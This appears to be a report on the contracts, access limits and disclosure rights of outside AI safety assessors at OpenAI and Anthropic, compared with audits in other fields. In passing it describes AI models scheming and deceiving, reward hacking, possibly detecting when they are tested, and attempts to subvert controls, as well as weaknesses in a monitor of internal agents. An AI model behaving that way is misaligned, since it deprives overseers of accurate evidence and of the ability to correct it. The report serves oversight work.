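Apollo Research is asking the broadest question. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected" models, saved copies from partway through training, training data, monitoring records and conversations with staff.

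METR has a narrower subject and more freedom within it. It will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for misbehaviour and for failures that the company's own tests may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it selected the run and that METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI probably would not have chosen its largest run if it wanted an easy test. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second project, which would test whether OpenAI's monitoring catches misbehaviour.

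According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from the nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly). They can read a large number of past transcripts and the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of which is available only inside the company. They can also run some of their own tests. The review starts in early December and runs through Christmas and New Year, when some of the people the staff need to question will presumably be away.

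Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. That needn't make it less useful, since OpenAI can act on a private finding the same day, but the public shouldn't count it as an outside check on the company.

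### Money, staff and disputes

Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR also takes no fees from the companies it assesses. If either organization writes a lenient report, neither a fixed price nor the hope of a future fee can explain it, which makes other pressures easier to identify.

Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Refusing that much money could be read as proof of independence, but one could also say that Goodfire has an unusually large reason to stay on good terms with a client that recently considered buying it.

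OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable when outsiders will see the company's most valuable secrets, but it also gives the company a say in who judges it. A company could cite a vague confidentiality concern to exclude a researcher who had publicly criticised it. The factory audits suggest that a team's composition can affect how many problems it reports.

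If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises it with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This is better than arguing with the person whose work is under review, but everyone who can settle the dispute still belongs to OpenAI or to the foundation above it.

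### What the embedded assessors may publish

The pilots give assessors more freedom to describe their work than the excerpts from 2025 do, but in one respect they give less freedom to report it.

| Subject | Excerpts released in 2025 | Published terms of the 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| The contract's terms | Confidential | Apollo and Transluce may explain their conditions and limits |
| Grounds for changing a report | None stated | Confidential or non-public information; for Apollo, an unfavourable finding isn't a sufficient reason |
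| Results from unreleased models | Written approval | Transluce may not publish results from internal-only models |
| What employees say | Covered by general confidentiality | Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence |
| Disputes | No procedure in the excerpts | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |

The right to describe the limits matters most. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the deal. If OpenAI removes evidence from one of its two planned reports, Apollo can tell readers about the removal and how much it weakens the conclusion. Transluce will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Under the 2025 excerpts, readers might never have learned that anything was missing.

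Readers can infer something from a redaction, but how much depends on how often the company also redacts harmless findings. Suppose one finding in five is bad for the company. If it redacts 80 per cent of the bad findings and 40 per cent of the harmless ones, a redacted finding has a 33 per cent chance of being bad, up from 20 per cent. If it redacts only 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Redacting a lot of harmless material therefore makes a company's redactions much less informative, whether or not it intends this.

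The rule about internal models lets Transluce publish only what it learns from models already on sale, yet Apollo's case for embedding rests on what models do inside the company before release. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete, unredacted findings. The committee could therefore learn that OpenAI's tests overlook deception in the company's newest model, while the public report covers only how well those tests worked on an older one. Transluce can, however, tell readers about the restriction.

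Apollo faces a similar obstacle with what OpenAI's staff tell it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish that information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of office gossip, but it also makes the least documented problems, such as a manager telling people to ignore an alarm, the hardest to report.

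### The critics' case

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets serious. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

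Von Arx cares about conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing". An assessor can request a document only if it knows or guesses that the document exists. A worried engineer can tell the assessor where to look, but probably won't if the company will hear about the conversation. The Dutch justice ministry's researchers had formal protections too, but much of the pressure on them came through informal channels that no document request would have uncovered.

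OpenAI replied to NPR that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because the assessors will see far more than outsiders normally do but much less than Altman promised in September.

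Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. He welcomes the pilots because OpenAI held them voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. The accord calls only for an independent evaluator, which is much easier to provide than one with an employee's access.

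Anthropic's pledge came first and, on paper, is broader than OpenAI's pilots, but Altman's pledge in September was just as broad. A company's promise will always look better when compared with another's signed terms, so it is more useful to compare whether evaluators at each company can read internal messages, question staff without supervision, publish findings about unreleased models and say publicly what the company refused. An outside assessment at Anthropic has already produced findings that aren't entirely reassuring. In November METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development, and NPR reports that it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its own successors.

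### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

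The published description could support either reading. OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and "relevant" data for a first stage, without saying who would choose them. The theory of incomplete contracts predicts trouble here, because the party that controls an asset usually gets its way on any point the agreement doesn't settle, and OpenAI controls the computers.

If Meinke is right, Apollo can't do what it set out to do. Only the first of the four claims in its scope is about training, and evidence from one part of one model's training can't show whether models have misbehaved during internal use or whether anyone would notice if they did. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the four claims. If Chen is right, Apollo will get the rest of the access later, and the dispute is about how soon.

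More time wouldn't solve the problem. In the earlier calculation of how many flaws a search finds, one assessor working full time would have a 70 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw in three weeks and a 91 per cent chance in six. Both figures assume that the flaw is somewhere the assessor can look. If it is in a part of the training that OpenAI hasn't opened, the chance is zero, even after four months.

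Apollo does have some protection, since it can explain the limits of its work and already does. Readers of its final report will know how narrow the search was, but people who read only a headline about independent assessors at OpenAI may not.

### Why assessors accept these terms, and what disclosure can fix

Apollo took the work even though, according to EconoTimes, it had said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Judging by its earlier arguments, it probably reasoned that if final tests miss the most serious risks, a restricted view of training may be worth more than another careful test of a finished model. Transluce says embedding will give it information that outside evaluators generally haven't had. It calls the pilot a first step, and has agreed with OpenAI that they intend to hold a more complete assessment with broader access in early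 2027.

Refusing would have had a downside too, because OpenAI might have chosen less demanding assessors, or none. An organisation that declines every imperfect offer keeps its reputation but learns nothing about the models. But assessors could use the same argument to justify accepting almost any terms, so it matters whether they have decided in advance which ones they would refuse.

Transluce will record its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate. A common standard makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing restriction, because readers know which items to expect. If several assessors use it, readers can also compare what different companies allow. In medicine, where each author decided what to mention, nearly three-quarters of the published trials in Kasenda's study didn't report the publication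 agreement that was in their protocol.

Disclosure works best for written terms. The strongest remaining pressure on an embedded assessor is the possibility of losing access next time, which can exist without being written into the contract. Transluce and OpenAI haven't settled the details of their 2027 assessment, so Transluce will probably write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. A standard can require an assessor to disclose that it hopes to return, but the company could still decline to invite it back after a critical report.

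Apollo's complaint is some evidence that assessors will speak out anyway. It criticised OpenAI at the start of a four-month project, while it was still negotiating for more access, when an organisation that wanted only to please its client would have been especially likely to stay quiet. Chen's reply also shows why others might hesitate. OpenAI treated a public statement about the limits of the work as an attempt to pressure it, although the agreement included the right to make such statements. Other assessors now have a reason to watch whether Apollo gets the access it asked for.

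## What AI evaluators found and disclosed under these contracts

Apollo's dispute with OpenAI concerns an assessment that has barely begun. METR, which takes no fee from the companies, has completed many assessments, so its record helps separate the effect of payment from the effect of access.

### Free access instead of a fee

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its donors include several foundations, The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED) and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but the companies give it access to models and a large amount of free credit for running them, which it uses for its own research as well as for evaluations.

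A company could therefore harm METR even if it owed METR no money. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still test whatever they sold to the public, but it would lose access to the unreleased models and internal records that its most important recent work depends on. In the earlier formula for concealment, V would stand for the value of this access instead of future profit. The access may be worth more to METR than a fee, since METR exists to find out what these models can do.

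Gyges (2026) thinks the dependence goes further, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. The point about authority seems the strongest, because Anthropic would still decide how long METR stayed on as an evaluator even if METR moved offices and recruited people with fewer friends in the industry.

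Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that assessors shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard, but an assessor can hardly avoid some operational dependence when it needs the company's models, computers and staff to do its work.

### What METR admitted about its pilot

METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. In its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, it did not need any company's approval for the public report. It sent each company a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits based on their comments, correcting errors or adding information.

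Each company could leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the departure. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started the pilot and left. Each company could also remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgement subjective. Several details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

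METR also described how its need for good working relationships affected its choices. That need was one reason it offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and says future assessments need clearer disclosure standards.

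Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but it can mislead readers if equally weak claims that flatter a company stay in. If METR had ten borderline observations in a company's favour and ten against, and applied a stricter standard only to the second ten, every sentence in its report could be true and readers would still get too favourable an impression. METR's statement doesn't show whether this happened.

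The admission is still more direct evidence than most surveys provide, because METR described specific choices in a specific project. It shows that an assessor can accommodate a company without receiving a fee, but it doesn't show that fees are harmless, since a fee could add to the pressure an assessor already feels.

A reader of METR's newsletter commented that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, but six large companies have since promised to use outside auditors, so METR may now be able to insist on better terms.

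### Agreeing with the conclusion and criticising the evidence

METR has also published criticism that a captured assessor would probably have withheld. Much of it concerns Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic shares non-public material with METR, which publishes a review.

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's criticism |
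|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | Agreed | The evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research by the models of mid-July | Agreed | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

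In the March review, METR worried that Claude Opus 4.6 might have detected when Anthropic was testing its behaviour, which would make the results less reliable. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests missed, and suspected there was more.

METR was more critical in its May review. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR added that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone.

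METR accepted it because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so since its release. Similarly, in March METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An assessor working before the release would have had no evidence from public use and might have reached a less favourable verdict from the remaining evidence, while the company could still have delayed the launch.

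In both cases, Anthropic planned to revise its report after receiving METR's comments. For each report, METR published a review of the original version and a review of the revised version, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This lets outsiders see what METR thought before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

The record fits two explanations. METR may have agreed with Anthropic's conclusions because they were right, as the lack of major incidents suggests. Or it may feel free to criticise the company's reasoning but hesitate to reject its conclusions, because that would damage the relationship far more. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) offers some evidence against the second explanation, because the disagreement was about whether the models had reached a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, which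 is more serious than a flawed survey.

METR has criticised other companies too. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

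Paid assessors would be a useful comparison, but few have a public record. Apollo may be an exception. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. In May 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and released a later version that it said behaved better.

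It is unclear whether Anthropic paid for that test, so the case doesn't prove that paid assessors are free to criticise. It does show that a company will sometimes publish a severe finding. Anthropic had already replaced the version that the advice concerned, so publishing it was easier than publishing a warning about a version it was about to sell.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

In its most extensive work at a single company, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR used free credit from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

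METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies only to tasks specified well enough for a benchmark to score. The evidence came largely from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
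| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's scores for the earlier period were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

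METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether those conclusions relied on redacted material.

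According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Bottlenecks could stop the acceleration, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the absence of any observed bottleneck as one of METR's central conclusions. Readers therefore have to accept an important claim without seeing the details behind it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In forensic psychology, allegiance to a client seems to be strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, so a second reader would be most useful for this material.

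News reports simplified the finding. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but did not mention that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter on 4 December 2026, but wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard to verify (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day, arguing that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but didn't prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). The distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's explanation covers what competitors might learn and the committee is not a competitor.

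### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote in private with what it published. In August 2026 the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a factor of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

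The public wording was defensible because 1.97 is less than two, but it made an uncertain estimate near the threshold sound clearly below it. Economic theory predicts this kind of gap when a client wants the truth for itself and a reassuring summary for everyone else. Industry sponsorship of drug trials is similarly linked to conclusions that agree less well with the results. METR could reveal the difference only because it had read both versions and Anthropic let it publish the comparison.

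It isn't obvious which result Anthropic wanted from METR. A high figure might have alarmed regulators, but it also supported the September call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to slow down. Anthropic's agreement with the findings is therefore weak evidence for or against METR's independence.

Anthropic had planned to let METR check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a practical reason, but outsiders still don't know how the computing power was divided. METR had no contract that could force Anthropic to continue, and could only tell readers what had happened.

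METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it is less likely to identify questions the conflicted person never asked. Like the prospect of repeat business, the prospect of a job gives individual staff a reason to please a company, even when their employer takes no money from it. METR's ban on company donations doesn't address this conflict, which will arise often in a small field where assessors and companies recruit the same experts.

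Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR published the criticism anyway. This is some evidence that an assessor hoping for future access will still publish criticism, though METR may have criticised the redactions less strongly than it would have with nothing to lose.

### When the deadline or the question was too small

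METR's evaluation of o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, shows the effect of a short deadline. METR wrote that it did the work in a relatively short time, used only simple software to help the model act on its own, and expected more effort to draw out better performance. A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week for their safety checks. OpenAI defended its balance between speed and thoroughness.

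The o3 evaluation was partly superficial, and by METR's own account it probably understated the model's capabilities. The launch date limited the work. A fixed price can't explain these shortcomings, because METR was unpaid. A larger fee might have let a different assessor put more people on the test, but it wouldn't have delayed the launch. METR disclosed the limits, so anyone who read past the main figure could treat it as a minimum estimate of the model's capabilities.

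FrontierMath raised a different problem, because a contract kept readers from learning the client's role. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released this benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems, written with more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the project only after that announcement.

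OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. It could see the problems and most of the solutions, although Epoch said the company had agreed orally not to train its models on them. Some of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. It admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner.

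The confidentiality term did harm because mathematicians couldn't decide whether to help OpenAI, and readers couldn't judge the score OpenAI reported for its own model on a benchmark it owned. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch made the problems easier. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April, the model scored about 10 per cent. The gap between the two scores isn't proof of contamination, because the public version was a different model from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI had probably allowed its version more computing power and used a different set of problems.

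As a remedy, Epoch withheld from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. A model that had memorised the other answers should do worse on these. With so few problems, though, the comparison can reveal a large advantage from memorisation but not a modest one. If a model scored 25 per cent on the other 250 problems and 10 per cent on these 50, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but it could easily explain scores of 25 and 20 per cent.

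In an older case, a client used a narrow audit to defend its product publicly. HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants, including through video interviews. After critics said its methods might be biased, it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue announced that, according to the audit, its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias.

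The auditors had examined one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and wrote in Fast Company that it didn't support a general claim about HireVue's assessments. The audit hadn't covered the analysis of applicants' faces or the predictions of job performance that drew much of the criticism. HireVue announced around the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis, which was some reason to leave facial analysis out. But anyone who read only the announcement could think the audit had answered the critics.

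This could have happened even if the auditors did careful work and reported it accurately. Like the assessor of the coding agent with the ten-minute limit, they answered a narrow question, and the client presented the result as the answer to a broader one. An assessor could reduce the risk by insisting on the right to approve public descriptions of its findings, or at least to correct them publicly.

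### The criticism nobody can count

Published criticism shows that assessors sometimes criticise their clients and that clients sometimes allow the criticism to be published. Where publication needs the client's approval, it can't show how often clients refuse. In the following example, there are 120 assessments and clients never block a favourable report.

| Critical reports written | Share of critical reports blocked | Reports published | Critical reports published | Critical share of published reports |
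|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| 48 | Half | 96 | 24 | 25% |
| 60 | Two-thirds | 80 | 20 | 25% |

A reader who sees that a quarter of the published reports are critical can't tell which row describes what happened, even though twice as many assessments found problems in the last row as in the first. If the reader also knew that there had been 120 assessments, they could tell the rows apart by working out how many reports were unpublished.

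METR did its early evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and asks readers not to describe the work as an audit. The lack of a public warning from METR in that period is therefore not evidence that it had nothing to warn about.

METR now provides more information about what its reports leave out. Sato, a METR employee, told a reader what types of material OpenAI had removed from METR's report on GPT-5: details of a checklist OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of it had affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust this, but they know what kinds of material to ask about.

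Even an assessor with full access may not examine what a company withholds from the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could compare them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence without marking specific redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discloses that METR didn't consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

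A company can also avoid an unwelcome report by refusing the test. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Testing was voluntary, so Anthropic could refuse, and the institute had no findings on that model to publish. The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic expected a bad result, since a company may object to the terms or the timing.

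Readers could treat every missing assessment as bad news, which would give safe companies a reason to cooperate. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, points out that this is harder for assessors to do. If they give their best guess about a company that won't share information, a company with unusually serious problems is better off staying silent. If they assume the worst, their ratings become misleading, and the company can tell its staff that the assessors don't know what they are talking about. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated companies on safety, gave Google a low score for security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the site less credible.

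Shlegeris adds that Redwood depends much less than some assessors on official relationships with AI companies, so losing them would be unpleasant but wouldn't threaten its existence. Such an assessor can report a refusal or publish an angry company's response at less risk to itself. It may also see less, because a company has little reason to open its records to an organisation it can't influence. Disclosure may therefore be riskiest for the assessors that have the most to disclose.

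## What happened when contract terms were changed

AI companies only began changing the terms they offer outside assessors in 2026, so nobody has yet measured how the changes affect the findings. Other fields have changed their terms and kept records from before and after. These records are weaker evidence than an experiment like the one in Gujarat, because other things usually changed in the same years.

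### When borrowers began paying for their own ratings

In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers (the borrowers) instead of investors, and Standard and Poor's did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds for different clients.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. Because S&P's ratings were compared with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the rise.

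The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had relaxed its standards for all bonds, the other bonds' ratings should have risen too.

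Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. One explanation is that issuers with a contract show the agency figures they keep from outsiders. This could explain why ratings rose for weak borrowers, for whom private figures may matter most, but it less obviously explains the rise among bonds with high fees. A client who pays an assessor may well give it both better information and a reason to be lenient.

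Charging investors instead creates a different conflict. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that ratings can favor the interests of the investors who pay for them, although scrutiny from a company's other investors can counteract this. An insurer that paid for AI safety tests might similarly welcome bad results, because they would justify higher premiums.

### Trials that had to name their outcome in advance

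Registering a drug trial means putting its design on public record before the first patient joins. The sponsor must name the primary outcome, the measure that will be used to judge whether the treatment worked. The sponsor can still choose a convenient question, but it can't quietly change it after seeing the results. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals made prior registration a condition for considering a trial for publication.

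Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and all of the later ones had.

| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
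|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57 to 8 per cent. Yet 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another measure related to heart disease. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that measure as the main result, and the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

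Other changes could also explain the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so new treatments had less to add. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The later trials also more often measured deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which are harder to reduce than blood pressure. This last change can't account for the whole fall. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, among trials whose primary outcome was death or serious illness, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

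Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain the change. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those trials still found no benefit. This suggests that a client's money has less influence when a public body oversees the trial and the outcome is on record. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall, and their data couldn't prove it, because other things also changed around 2000.

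A comparison of more recent trials suggests a smaller effect. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials of similar treatments and found that the treatments tended to look better in trials that hadn't been registered in advance. If trials registered in advance showed a 20 per cent cut in the odds of a bad outcome, the others would typically show a cut of about 35 per cent. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

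Many researchers don't keep to the outcome they registered. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined checks of 6,314 studies, nearly all medical. It estimated that between 29 and 37 per cent of studies had at least one discrepancy between their registered and published primary outcomes.

Researchers can also edit a registry entry during a trial. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, traced the earlier versions of entries for 292 trials at German university hospitals. In 55 per cent of the trials, the researchers had changed a primary outcome, and in 23 per cent they had made a major change, such as dropping the outcome or promoting a secondary one. Of the 161 publications from trials with a change, only two mentioned it. In 14 per cent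 of the trials, a reader who checked the publication against the latest entry would have found no discrepancy, because the change had been made in an earlier version.

Some of these changes are innocent, such as measuring a result after 48 hours instead of 24. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that six of the 16 changes whose effect could be judged favoured a statistically significant result. But few people look for changes. In one experiment, medical journals sent peer reviewers the registered details of the studies they were reviewing, and this didn't reduce the discrepancies.

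If AI companies registered their commissioned tests in the same way, readers could see whether an assessor had changed the measure of success. The company in the coding-agent example could still have limited the tasks to ten minutes, but it would have had to publish that limit before it had a result to advertise.

### Rules written after a laboratory invented its data

In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. Chemical companies hired it to test whether their products harmed animals, and regulators relied on its reports. Its staff secretly replaced dead rats with live ones and invented body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. In October 1983, a federal court convicted three former senior IBT employees of mail fraud and of lying to the government. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 1983)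 said that it had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data and that many of them later needed lengthy retesting.

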